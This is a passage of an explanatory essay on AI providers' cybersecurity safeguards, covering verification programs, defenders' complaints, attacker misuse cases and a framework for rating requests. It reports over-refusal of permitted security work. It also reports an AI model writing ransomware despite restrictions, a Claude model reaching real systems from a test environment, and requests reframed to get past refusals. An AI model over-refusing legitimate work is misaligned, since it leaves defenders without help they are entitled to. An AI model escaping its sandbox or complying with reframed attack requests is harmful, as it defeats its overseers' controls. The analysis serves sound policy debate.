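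Defense Access would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had applied in advance, because Anthropic aims to decide applications within two days and Hugging Face needed answers within hours. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that some applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs were approved within one business day. It recommends that every company that defends software have at least one verified account ready before its next incident. This advice is sensible, inexpensive to follow, and compatible with Hugging Face's advice to keep a local model ready. A small company may find the account much easier to arrange than the hardware for a local model.

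### What researchers told TechCrunch

A week after Hugging Face's first disclosure, TechCrunch published interviews with people who look for vulnerabilities and write exploits for a living. Antipov (2026) retells them for a Russian security-news site in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (roughly, "Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain").

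Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that defenders need exploits because it is hard to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable, may depend on a rare configuration, or may not let an attacker do what the developers fear. An assistant that points out a flaw but won't help test it leaves the defender unsure whether the flaw is dangerous.

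Some researchers complained that, even after verification, the same request could get a detailed answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another. This is plausible, because models' answers vary and providers adjust their safeguards. The inconsistency makes planning difficult, because a method that worked on Monday may fail during an incident on Saturday.

People outside the programs fared worse. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task, which made it almost useless for finding flaws. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argued that such restrictions push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open-weight models, including the GLM family.

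Some users run local models to keep their work confidential rather than to avoid refusals. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit broker Crowdfense, said colleagues mainly used leading hosted models for reverse engineering, but preferred local ones for finding flaws and writing exploits so that the material stayed under the company's control. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars and loses much of that value if it leaks, so Crowdfense would have a reason to keep this work in-house even if hosted models never refused. Its use of hosted models also suggests that they were useful for reverse engineering in mid-2026, despite the filters.

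Other researchers didn't see the filters as a serious obstacle. They used AI for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, working out what functions do and writing small helper tools, and looked for the flaws themselves. This fits the EURECOM study, in which participants asked for summaries far more often than they searched for vulnerabilities. So how much a filter hinders researchers depends a lot on which tasks they give to AI.

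These interviews show what kinds of problems people run into, but not how common they are. The people quoted work mainly in offensive security, where providers restrict the most, and each story rests on the teller's word. The smartphone employee's complaint in particular can't be checked, because neither the employee nor the company is named. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) gives some support for the trend toward several models. It reported in September that refusals were leading security vendors to combine models and host open-weight ones themselves.

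### A developer working on their own product

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026), a post on a software engineer's personal blog, describes a more ordinary case. The engineer asked Claude Code whether a product they were working on had any security problems that would be easy to fix. Claude found one that needed a one-line change. The engineer told it to go ahead, but a safeguard then stopped the work.

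Anthropic's published rules list fixing known flaws as benign, so this was probably a false positive. It was especially irritating because the model had already revealed the flaw, so withholding the repair from the developer wouldn't have stopped an attacker from learning where the weakness was.

The engineer also reported earlier blocks on a different kind of request. When someone publishes an exploit for software the product uses, the engineer wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to work against the product. Claude passed these requests to an older model, which also resisted. The blocks may well follow Anthropic's policy, because adapting a public exploit is close to exploit development, whoever owns the target. The engineer presents both kinds of block as the same failure, but better classifiers would mainly fix the other kind, while getting help with adapting exploits requires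 a different policy or a verified account.

The engineer did not want to apply for verification. The post's objections are the wait of several business days, the identity document required, the loss of any exemption from data retention and the possibility of rejection. The objection about data retention is too broad, since Anthropic lets organizations with an existing exemption keep it for internal work. The others are accurate, and they matter more to someone with a single line to fix than to a security team that will use the account every day.

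Instead, the engineer used open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, to confirm the flaw, help repair it and check that the repair worked. The hosting company could still see the code, so this was less private than Hugging Face's solution. The case rests on one angry person's report, which doesn't describe the flaw, but it is useful because most of the other cases involve security professionals. A product engineer who checks for flaws occasionally is much less likely to have a verified account.

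### Attackers who used hosted assistants

Published cases of misuse also come mostly from organizations with a stake in them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group linked to China had used Claude Code for reconnaissance and intrusion against about 30 targets. A wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, describes the group as the well-resourced, persistent kind usually associated with states. Such a group probably has its own experts, so the case is better evidence that an assistant can speed up capable attackers than that it can replace skill.

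Anthropic could see this campaign because the group used its service. The company therefore has evidence nobody else has, and outsiders have to rely heavily on its account of how much Claude contributed.

The evidence for the breach described in the wiki entry comes from the attacker's own material, which the security firm Gambit Security recovered. Gambit disclosed the case in late February 2026. One person had spent about seven weeks attacking nine Mexican government targets with the help of two AI platforms. Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems, helped investigate the part of the case involving a water utility. Investigators did not attribute the attack to a state.

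According to the wiki entry, a breach on this scale would previously have required a team. If so, this is a stronger case of uplift than the espionage campaign, because the assistants did work that one person could not have done alone in seven weeks. But the entry's claim is an estimate, since nobody knows how far the same person would have got in that time with ordinary hacking tools, which would depend partly on their skill.

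Anthropic published another collection of cases on September 10, 2026. According to the summary on its *Security* page, its threat-intelligence team identified and disrupted operations over eight months in which attackers "tried to use Claude for malicious activity." That wording covers both attackers who got substantial help and those who got hardly any. The difference matters more than the number of operations when judging safeguards, because an attacker who tried and failed is evidence in the safeguards' favor.

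### Google's zero-day case and the first autonomous ransomware

In May 2026 Google's threat-intelligence group reported what it considered the first known case of attackers using AI to find an unknown flaw and write an exploit for it. Accounts disagree on how much the AI did and how far the attack got. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes an AI system that found the flaw and built an exploit, which was then deployed. According to jcmunera, a personal blog, the attackers used AI to help them do both, and Google spotted the activity before they could use the exploit on a large scale.

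Limited use before Google stepped in might explain part of the disagreement. But a system that finds and exploits a flaw by itself helps attackers far more than one that assists people who already know how. Both accounts are second-hand, so it is safer to conclude only that AI contributed to a real exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that how much it contributed is uncertain.

In July the security company Sysdig reported the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, which it named Jadepuffer. Later that month it described a new version aimed at trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Forlini attributes both findings to Sysdig alone. The company sells protection against such attacks, which is a good reason to want a second investigation before treating its findings as established.

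Claims that an AI attack is the "first" of its kind are also unreliable, because an attack by an AI agent may look the same from outside as one by a person with good scripts. Hugging Face assumed that people had started the attack on its systems, and later learned that the agents belonged to OpenAI. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. These incidents are serious, but they aren't misuse by customers, and a filter on customers' requests wouldn't prevent them. Counting them as AI-assisted crime would overstate what such filters could achieve.

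### From "little evidence" to "a marked rise"

NCC Group responds to many attacks, so it can give a broader picture than a single case. In its *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), a comment on the international report of that name, Anley said the company saw attackers using AI to deceive people but had "little evidence" of AI coordinating and carrying out attacks. Anley expected this to change, and thought the change would show up as faster and more competent attackers.

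This suggests that such attacks were still unusual at the start of the year. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's disclosure three months earlier, because an incident-response company sees only its own clients' cases, and a campaign against about 30 targets could easily include none of those clients.

On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

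The warning supports both sides of the argument about safeguards. Attackers use open models, as Delangue and Thompson say, and no provider's filter applies to those. But people also pay for resold access to hosted models, which presumably offer some attackers something they can't get from open models at the same price. A provider that detects the resale can remove that advantage by closing the accounts, at least for a while. Filters on individual requests may also help, though the warning doesn't show how often they stopped anyone.

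### Why IDA and Ghidra have no misuse reports

Attackers can use a disassembler for the same tasks as defenders. Someone who compares a patched program with the old version can check the repair, or learn about the flaw and use it to attack people who haven't updated.

Ghidra and IDA Pro can run entirely offline, so NSA and Hex-Rays can't monitor how people use them the way an AI company monitors its assistant. Someone with a pirated copy of IDA Pro also never goes through Hex-Rays's identity checks, so the company wouldn't have their name.

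The victim usually can't tell which tool the attacker used either. A server's log may record the input that exploited a flaw, but not whether the attacker found it with IDA, with Ghidra or by guessing. Investigators might learn this from a seized computer, private messages or a confession. The lack of regular misuse reports from the makers of these tools is therefore very weak evidence that attackers don't use them. Comparing the number of known misuse cases for AI and for IDA would mostly show how much each company can see.

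### Which cases become public

Whether a case in this debate becomes public nearly always depends on who knows about it and whether they have a reason to talk.

| What happens | Who knows | How the public might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocks a defender | The defender | A complaint, blog post or interview |
| An assistant helps a defender without trouble | The defender | Rarely, because it isn't news |
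| A safeguard makes an attacker give up | The attacker; the provider sees only a blocked request | Almost never |
| A provider catches an attacker using its model | The provider | A misuse report, if the provider publishes one |
| An attacker uses a hosted model unnoticed | The attacker | Investigators recover the attacker's files |
| An attacker uses an open-weight model or a disassembler | The attacker | Investigators recover the attacker's files |

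Suppose a filter blocks 50 defenders and makes 50 attackers give up. If ten of the defenders complain publicly and none of the attackers do, the public record contains ten failures and no successes. The record would be the same if the filter had deterred no attackers. Complaints are good evidence that a problem exists and often show what kind it is, but more complaints can't show whether the filter is worthwhile.

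Misuse reports have a different bias, because each company sees only what happens on its own service and decides which cases to publish and how to describe them. A detailed report can make the company look vigilant, and also advertises how capable its model is. An increase in reported cases might mean more attackers, better detection or more willingness to publish. A single case can also be evidence both for and against the safeguards, because the attacker got some help before the company stopped them.

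Files recovered from attackers, like those in the Mexican case, avoid some of these problems because neither the provider nor a frustrated customer chose what to keep. They could show which requests the models refused and what the attacker did next. The blocks achieved little if attackers usually rephrased the request and carried on, or switched to an open-weight model within minutes, but they did some good if attackers lost days or dropped a target, which no complaint or misuse report would reveal. These files still come only from attackers who were caught, and they may be less careful than the rest.

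## Reasons given for treating the two differently

With so little direct evidence about harm, people who defend stricter rules for assistants mostly argue from what an assistant can do and how its maker sells it. Five reasons come up repeatedly. Each can be tested against an open-weight model on someone's own computer, which has an assistant's skill but, like Ghidra, no provider watching its use. Reasons that still apply to that model concern the technology, and the rest concern only how companies deliver it. It also matters whether a reason supports limits on analysis, on exploit writing or on both, since many security defenders analyze software every day and rarely write an exploit.

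### Skill that the user doesn't have

A decompiler shows the line `if ( v2 > 0x10 )`, but the user has to notice that the check lets through a text of exactly 16 characters. An assistant can point out the mistake and may be able to write code that exploits it.

Schneier's essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) argues that skill and ability used to go together. In 1998 the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that its members could bring the internet down in half an hour. Schneier considers some of this bravado, but attacks did take skill. Later, "script kiddies" ran other people's attack tools without understanding them. AI models further widen the gap between skill and ability, because they can break into networks and steal data with little direction.

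Schneier worries about who gains the ability to do harm. Doctors know how to poison people, and bridge engineers know where to place explosives. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because their long training also gives them a moral code, whereas people who gain the ability without the training often belong to no profession and follow no professional norms.

The claim about skill is stronger than the claim about norms. In the EURECOM experiment, the assistant helped novices understand programs, though all of them had some training. But training doesn't prevent all misuse. The group linked to China that used Claude Code against about 30 targets was probably well trained.

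Schneier's argument applies fully to a downloaded model, so it does distinguish between the technologies, but it doesn't separate AI from every older tool. Metasploit, a free framework for building and launching exploits, also carries out part of an attack for its user, so the argument groups it with AI assistants rather than decompilers. However, Metasploit's ready-made exploits work against flaws that somebody has already found and that owners can often patch, while an assistant may find a new one.

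The skill argument supports limits on exploit writing much better than limits on analysis. Someone who receives an explanation of a decompiled function still has to do most of the work of an attack, unlike someone who receives a working exploit. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its draft scale for jailbreak severity, which lowers the score if only some of a model's answers work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

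Schneier does not conclude that companies should restrict their models. He expects guardrails to fail in the long run, because people will share open models as they once shared script-kiddie tools. He also does not think developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, since a model needs it to find and repair flaws.

### A point where someone can step in

The provider of a hosted model can read a request and block it, but nobody can do that to a person using Ghidra at home. This difference depends entirely on the provider hosting the model, so it disappears once someone runs a downloaded copy. For that reason, Schneier thinks that having hosted models report malicious requests to the authorities would gain "a few months at best".

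The ability to screen requests isn't unique to AI assistants. IDA's free edition sends code to Hex-Rays' servers for decompilation, so the company could in principle inspect each function and refuse to decompile some, though it hasn't announced any such filter.

In March 2021 a researcher reverse engineered Microsoft's fixes for a group of flaws in its Exchange mail server and uploaded a proof-of-concept exploit to GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code. Chinese state-sponsored groups were already attacking servers through these flaws. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the code six hours later, setting off an outcry across the industry, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Three months later GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced rules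 that explicitly permit dual-use security research. GitHub now assumes that people who post such material mean well, but it bans using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs from it.

A company that could see and delete exploits decided to allow most of them. A hosted provider can enforce a restriction and the NSA can't, but the ability to enforce a restriction doesn't justify it, so there must be some other good reason for it.

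This reason means an AI provider can monitor users instead of blocking requests. The provider can answer a question about a decompiled function and still close the account later if the user starts attacking someone, whereas Hex-Rays would never know about the attack. On its own, the reason doesn't favor limits on exploit writing over limits on analysis.

### Many targets at once

A person with IDA examines one program at a time, while someone with enough money can run hundreds of AI agents at once. Anthropic treats breadth as a separate danger in its severity scale, because a technique that works on many flaws lets an attacker hit many targets.

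Older tools also work in bulk. IDA can process thousands of binaries overnight without its graphical interface, but somebody still has to read the results. An assistant can also make judgments in bulk, so the argument from scale is mostly the argument about skill applied to more binaries. Scale also depends partly on how the tool is delivered. A hosted provider supplies the computers, while the local model in Talos' test was limited by an ordinary PC. An attacker can avoid that limit by paying to rent hardware for an open-weight model.

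Scale also helps defenders, but probably less than it helps attackers. An attacker who searches a hundred programs may need only one usable flaw, while the defenders of those programs have to repair every flaw. Project Glasswing has shown how far repairs can fall behind the discovery of flaws.

This supports limits on mass production of exploits, and perhaps closer attention to accounts that probe many organizations' systems. It is a poor reason to refuse to explain a single function. High volume isn't a reliable warning sign either, since Hugging Face's responders had to work through more than 17,000 logged events.

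### Pressure on the companies

Critics cite fear of a government ban more often than the companies do. Schneier wrote in August, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, that this fear is why US companies limit access to their most sophisticated models. The June export order made the fear reasonable. Sobhan reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", and other experts warned that companies might now remove abilities that defenders rely on.

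Nothing comparable has happened to Hex-Rays, and a government agency publishes Ghidra. Part of the difference is probably that misuse of a disassembler rarely comes to light.

The amount of pressure depends on the company rather than the technology. The developer of an open-weight model may face it before release, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Pressure also explains why providers have strict rules without justifying them. Officials may know something about the danger that the public doesn't, but a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has an incentive to block whatever looks alarming, which may not be what helps attackers most. According to Axios, Amazon's concern about Fable centered on proofs of concept, which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws. This kind of pressure can therefore lead companies to restrict both analysis and exploit writing without evidence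 that both are dangerous.

### Tools that were already there

Decompilers were already common when today's norms took shape, and people rarely ask whether they should be. The more serious version of this argument is about what a tool adds to the means attackers already have, since precedent alone sounds like mere habit.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have received a higher severity score than the same jailbreak today. The model would do the same thing in both cases, but the jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

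Judged by what it adds to attackers' capabilities, a decompiler offers almost nothing new, since attackers all have one already. Restricting decompilers now would therefore achieve little. Their availability doesn't prove that releasing them was harmless, though, since they became common partly because nobody restricted them.

This reason applies to a task only until open-weight models can do it well. After that, a hosted assistant that does the same task is in the same position as Ghidra. Open-weight models can probably already explain ordinary decompiled code well, and their results in CyberDualEval suggest they are getting close to writing exploits well for known flaws in source code. The leading closed models were still well ahead at finding new flaws in Windows binaries, so for now the reason supports some limits on analysis there as well.

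### Security tools that vendors do restrict

Some security tools are restricted. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, lets a hired team imitate a sophisticated attacker inside a client's network. It plants a small program on a machine and controls that machine remotely. Fortra, which sells it, writes that it "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates."

Fortra checks every order and trial request for red flags and considers whether the buyer's planned use is plausible. Only customers who pass can download the software. The trial version is worse at evading defenses, similar to how AI companies send some requests to a weaker model. The licensed version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates. According to Fortra's purchase page, the US government also requires vetting.

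The British company MDSec is stricter with Nighthawk, a similar product. The UK controls Nighthawk's export as software for operating "intrusion software", the category that caused trouble in 2013. MDSec's *Nighthawk* says the company asks who ultimately owns each buyer, sells at least three seats at a time and turns away individuals. Prospective customers can try the product only in an MDSec-hosted lab. Every copy is unique and watermarked, and MDSec reserves the right to revoke the license of anyone who misuses it. It has rejected many more inquiries than it has accepted.

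MDSec does not control Nighthawk once a customer has it, so its restrictions show that a vendor can keep some influence over a tool without reading every command. They also resemble the restrictions on the AI companies' upper tiers, which exclude most individuals too. Because MDSec's restrictions cover software for carrying out attacks, they are a precedent for restricting exploit writing but a weak one for restricting analysis.

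Vetting alone did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals. The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (nexus-decode, 2019) said that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were using clearly cracked copies. Ransomware gangs used the software in dozens of attacks on health-care institutions.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a legal and technical campaign against unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike with the tool's vendor, Fortra, and a health-care security group. A US court let them pursue the servers behind the attacks, and police in several countries joined the campaign. The number of unauthorized copies in use fell 80 percent in the two years to March 2025, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

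That figure comes from the vendor, and it doesn't show whether attacks fell or attackers changed tools. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* gives some evidence that they changed tools. Cobalt Strike's share of the control servers that the company detected for offensive security tools fell from two thirds in 2024 to about half in 2025, while three competitors, RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell, grew noticeably. But the company keeps adding new detections, so part of that drop may come from better coverage of the other tools. The crackdown probably made Cobalt Strike harder for criminals to use, but nobody has shown how much harder it made their attacks.

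### Older disputes over releasing tools

Security researchers have argued since at least April 1995 about releasing tools that attackers could also use. That month, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for weaknesses. Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, compared releasing it to handing out rocket launchers at libraries and schools. Farmer expected some people to suffer serious damage but thought administrators would fix their systems if they could see the holes. His employer, Silicon Graphics, told him not to publish, and he lost his job.

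Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported tens of thousands of downloads within two days and no wave of attacks by the end of the week. Bill Cheswick of Bell Laboratories told the magazine that "the bad guys already have these tools" and that defenders had more trouble getting them. A week is too short to show whether the release did harm, but Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) adds that Parker conceded a month later that his predictions had yet to come true. The newsletter, which a free-speech group sponsored, clearly sides with Farmer, but it also reports that he still found unpatched weaknesses when he surveyed thousands of websites in 1996.

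SATAN is a limited guide to current models because it only found weaknesses, and the user had to exploit them. Later disputes were about tools that do more of the attacker's work. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* argues against publishing them because top intrusion groups are few and don't attack everyone, while a free tool gives their methods to even the least skilled criminals. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes a related complaint that free tools spare attackers the cost of developing their own. Supporters of publication reply that defenders need to practice against realistic attacks, and that capable attackers will work out the methods anyway.

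Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's attack-simulation team, takes a middle position in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. He thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, partly because turning a published technique into an attack used to take skill. Less experienced attackers had to build a lab, fix what failed and practice, which gave defenders time, but AI models shorten that process. Fussell expects researchers to share their most advanced work in private groups, which would make the field harder for newcomers to enter. If he is right, trainees will depend more on assistants for explanations just as providers are deciding which explanations to block.

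### The case against restricting assistants

The simplest objection is that governments should punish people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool itself. A security blog post, flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, calls this Washington's "standing doctrine". That overstates it, since US law also bans trafficking in circumvention tools and controls the export of some intrusion software. The principle still has considerable merit. A court can consider whom someone attacked, whether they had permission and what they did with the results, which a classifier usually can't. Punishing only misuse also leaves honest analysts free to use the tool.

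A rule that targets the assistant has to distinguish between requests that may be identical. According to the same post, nobody can patch a flaw without finding it, which fits Moussouris's argument about Fable for Luta Security. A filter that reliably stops people from finding flaws therefore also stops them from fixing those flaws.

Restrictions might still be justified if they kept the ability away from attackers, but Schneier's August essay calls all such controls "futile". He notes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software around it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, a free model that rivals its US competitors, and Schneier puts any remaining American lead at a few months. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controls on nuclear weapons work to some degree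 because the weapons need enriched uranium, a scarce material with no equivalent in AI.

If attackers can switch to other models, the restrictions burden the people who follow rules. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." A hospital's security team, unlike a ransomware gang, may need its employer's approval to use a Chinese model. Cisco Talos argues that defenders are increasingly accepting these restrictions without getting a more capable model in return. Schneier expects the damage to grow, because newer models will attack software that older models wrote, and defenders will need models at least as good to protect it.

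Together these arguments make a strong case against broad restrictions on analysis, but a weaker one against narrower limits. Punishment works only if someone catches the attacker, and police may be unable to reach one who is abroad or works for a state. Reproducing a finding with a substitute is easier than making it, because the people who set up the test know there is something to find. According to Axios, signatories of the open letter about Fable complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Losing those models would matter little if the remaining ones were just as good, and attackers can also use any advantage the best models offer.

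### What a delay is worth

Some opponents of restrictions accept that they can slow attackers down. Brian Williamson, a consultant who argued against restricting defenders in a piece for the think tank CEPA, says of the effect on determined hackers, "At best, it may delay them." Schneier's few months are also a delay, so the disagreement is largely about whether a delay is worthwhile.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner gives up on keeping dangerous abilities from spreading and recommends making good use of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability, usually at great expense, and the point when it becomes cheap and widely available. Anthropic gives the same justification for releasing Mythos to selected organizations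 first. Anthropic says this gave them "a window of time" to find and fix flaws.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws, and defenders who can use it repair 100 a month. Suppose also that a restriction keeps attackers from using such a model for four months. If the restriction is badly designed, it also slows defenders to 40 repairs a month during that time. Each month that a flaw stays open and attackers can find it counts as one flaw-month of exposure.

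| | Flaws still open when attackers get the ability | Total exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Attackers wait four months, defenders work at full speed | 600 | 1,800 |
| Attackers wait four months, defenders work slowly | 840 | about 3,500 |
| Attackers use an equally good substitute at once, defenders work slowly | 1,000 | about 7,200 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and real flaws differ enormously in importance, but the table illustrates both sides of the argument. Even a clumsy restriction helps if it actually delays attackers, but it does harm if it doesn't. With defenders slowed this much, it would have to delay more than 60 percent of attackers to be better than no restriction. If verified defenders keep working at full speed, delaying even a few attackers is a gain.

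In practice, defenders may not use the time this well. By early November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the findings the company had reported to them. A buffer of a few months would leave most of those flaws unpatched, though it would help more if defenders fixed the worst ones first.

Making misuse harder and more expensive can matter even when it doesn't clearly delay it. Anthropic claims only that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort", not that they are unbeatable. A state agency can supply the money and effort, but a criminal who wants quick money may give up or settle for a weaker model. Substitutes have drawbacks too, such as hardware expenses, setup time and worse results. Criminals kept using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike although Metasploit was free, and some now pay for resold access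 to hosted models. They presumably wouldn't bother if the alternatives were just as good.

How far this reply justifies a restriction depends on which step the restriction slows. Fussell describes a past delay between learning about a technique and being able to attack with it. Limits on exploit writing could restore part of that delay, but they would also hinder testers who need an exploit to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. Limits on analysis are harder to defend on these grounds, because defenders need the analysis to finish their repairs before attackers are able to exploit the flaws.

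## How safeguards for security work could be scoped

If limits on exploit writing are easier to justify than limits on analysis, a provider needs a way to tell the two apart. It can check what the user requests, who the user is, whether they have permission, or how they use the account over time. A developer can also keep attack material out of a model's training data, which affects downloaded copies too.

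### Rating the content of a request

In February 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, by Linder, Segal and colleagues, proposed a detailed scheme for judging requests. Most of the team works at the AI security company Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute funded part of the work. The team had found that the framing of a request strongly affects how models respond. Three leading models refused to use a set of cloud credentials to search storage for password files, download them and delete the logs, but all three complied when the same request had a different opening.

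Linder and colleagues therefore ignore the stated purpose and rate the technical substance on five scales.

| Dimension | What the raters estimate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of a whole attack the answer would carry out, given the work still left to do | None, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant harm | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |
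| Technical complexity | How much security expertise a correct answer shows, whatever the user already knows | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the defenses of the user or their organization | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such a request | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common |

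They illustrate the first scale with requests about one private codebase. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning for common flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes an exploit for each flaw, it contributes meaningfully. If it then finds targets online and attacks them, it has done nearly all the work of the attack.

Technical complexity is a reason both for and against restricting an answer. An expert-level answer gives an unskilled attacker help that a web search would not, but it also gives that help to a small company without a security team.

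Even with the ratings, each provider has to choose a rule for what to refuse. The strictest of three example rules allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit. Linder and colleagues write that this rule would certainly block many useful defensive requests.

Linder and colleagues built the scales by having experts write and rate requests, then look for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They changed the scales whenever such a pair turned up. This is a sensible way to build a checklist, but it doesn't test whether using the checklist stops attackers or helps defenders. The experts also disagreed on some ratings, especially on how common a request is. Linder and colleagues think that rating should come from real traffic data, which only the providers have.

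Rating requests by how risky, common and technical they are can separate those that standard attack categories group together. For example, asking how to make a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows falls under the same attack technique as asking how to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common, and the Cisco request as medium-risk, uncommon and much more technical.

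Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, an earlier policy analysis, adds the age of a flaw as a criterion. A provider might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw published this week but allow one for an old flaw that most owners have patched. This is reasonable for most software, but it would leave hospital equipment exposed if the manufacturer no longer patches it.

Irregular also points out that, besides simply allowing or refusing a request, a provider can allow it and monitor the user, allow it after verification, or refuse it and keep monitoring the user.

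### Three requests on the five scales

The ratings below are illustrative. Linder and colleagues did not rate these requests, and another analyst might rate several of them a level higher or lower.

| | Explain a function from a malware sample | Judge whether a crash in one's own product is a security flaw | Write a working exploit for another company's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Minimal | Meaningful |
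| Offensive risk | Low | Medium | High |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The malware request and the exploit request are easy to tell apart. An explanation of malware might help someone copy a technique, but they would still have to do most of the work. The exploit has some defensive value, for instance to a hired tester, but it also completes much of the work an attack requires.

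The request about the crash is harder to rate because an attacker who has crashed someone else's program wants to know the same thing as its developer. Raters who look only at technical content have to assume that the program could be anyone's, even though the words "one's own product" make the request sound harmless.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a monitoring system to stop raising alerts about out-of-hours data transfers to certain addresses, which someone stealing data might want. This request has the same ratings as the crash, except on the scale for how common it is, where it is rated less common. A provider that relied on the other four scales would have to treat a developer fixing a bug and a possible data thief alike.

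The example rules also leave some doubt about whether the malware request would be allowed. The strictest rule, as described, would allow it, but a table in the paper shows a request with the same risk and benefit being refused under that rule.

Using Irregular's range of responses, a provider could allow the malware request, allow the crash request while monitoring the account, and require verification for the exploit.

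### What an identity check can establish

An identity check can link an account to a real person or company. This makes misuse riskier for the user and returning after a ban harder, particularly at OpenAI, which lets each person verify only one account or organization. But verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal the purpose of a particular request.

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes both kinds of error. In April, Claude Code blocked Helton's question about new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. Helton applied to Anthropic's verification program and was approved a few days later for dual-use work, which did not include writing ransomware. Helton reports that Claude Code then wrote ransomware anyway. This was one person's test of an older version of the verification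 program, so it isn't evidence of what the current tiers allow.

Helton compares verification to the know-your-customer rules for banks. Under those rules, banks check a customer's identity, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. By that standard, a passport check is only a first step. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organizations that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and uses them alongside other safeguards.

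These programs also judge whether an applicant deserves access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company first verifies that the applicant's business is real, and OpenAI then decides whether the business is eligible and suitable. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Unknown researchers can't compete with that lobbying, even if they can prove who they are.

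### Evidence of permission

Computer-crime law and the providers' own policies depend heavily on whether the user has permission, so evidence of permission would often be more useful than an identity document such as a passport. That evidence could be proof that the user controls a system, a contract that defines a test, or signs of an active incident.

Control of the target is the easiest to check automatically. For another purpose, Anthropic already has applicants who use Claude through a cloud provider run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account (the steps are on its program page). An AI provider could require a similar check before an agent attacks a server.

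A testing contract lists systems, dates and methods, so a provider could restrict the agent to the addresses of those systems. OpenAI and Anthropic require permission for such tests, but neither describes checking it for individual tests, which leaves them relying on the customer's word.

An incident is the hardest to prove because the evidence is usually a log, which an attacker can also supply. A provider could instead let a verified account declare an incident, then loosen the filters for that account for a few hours and review the activity afterwards.

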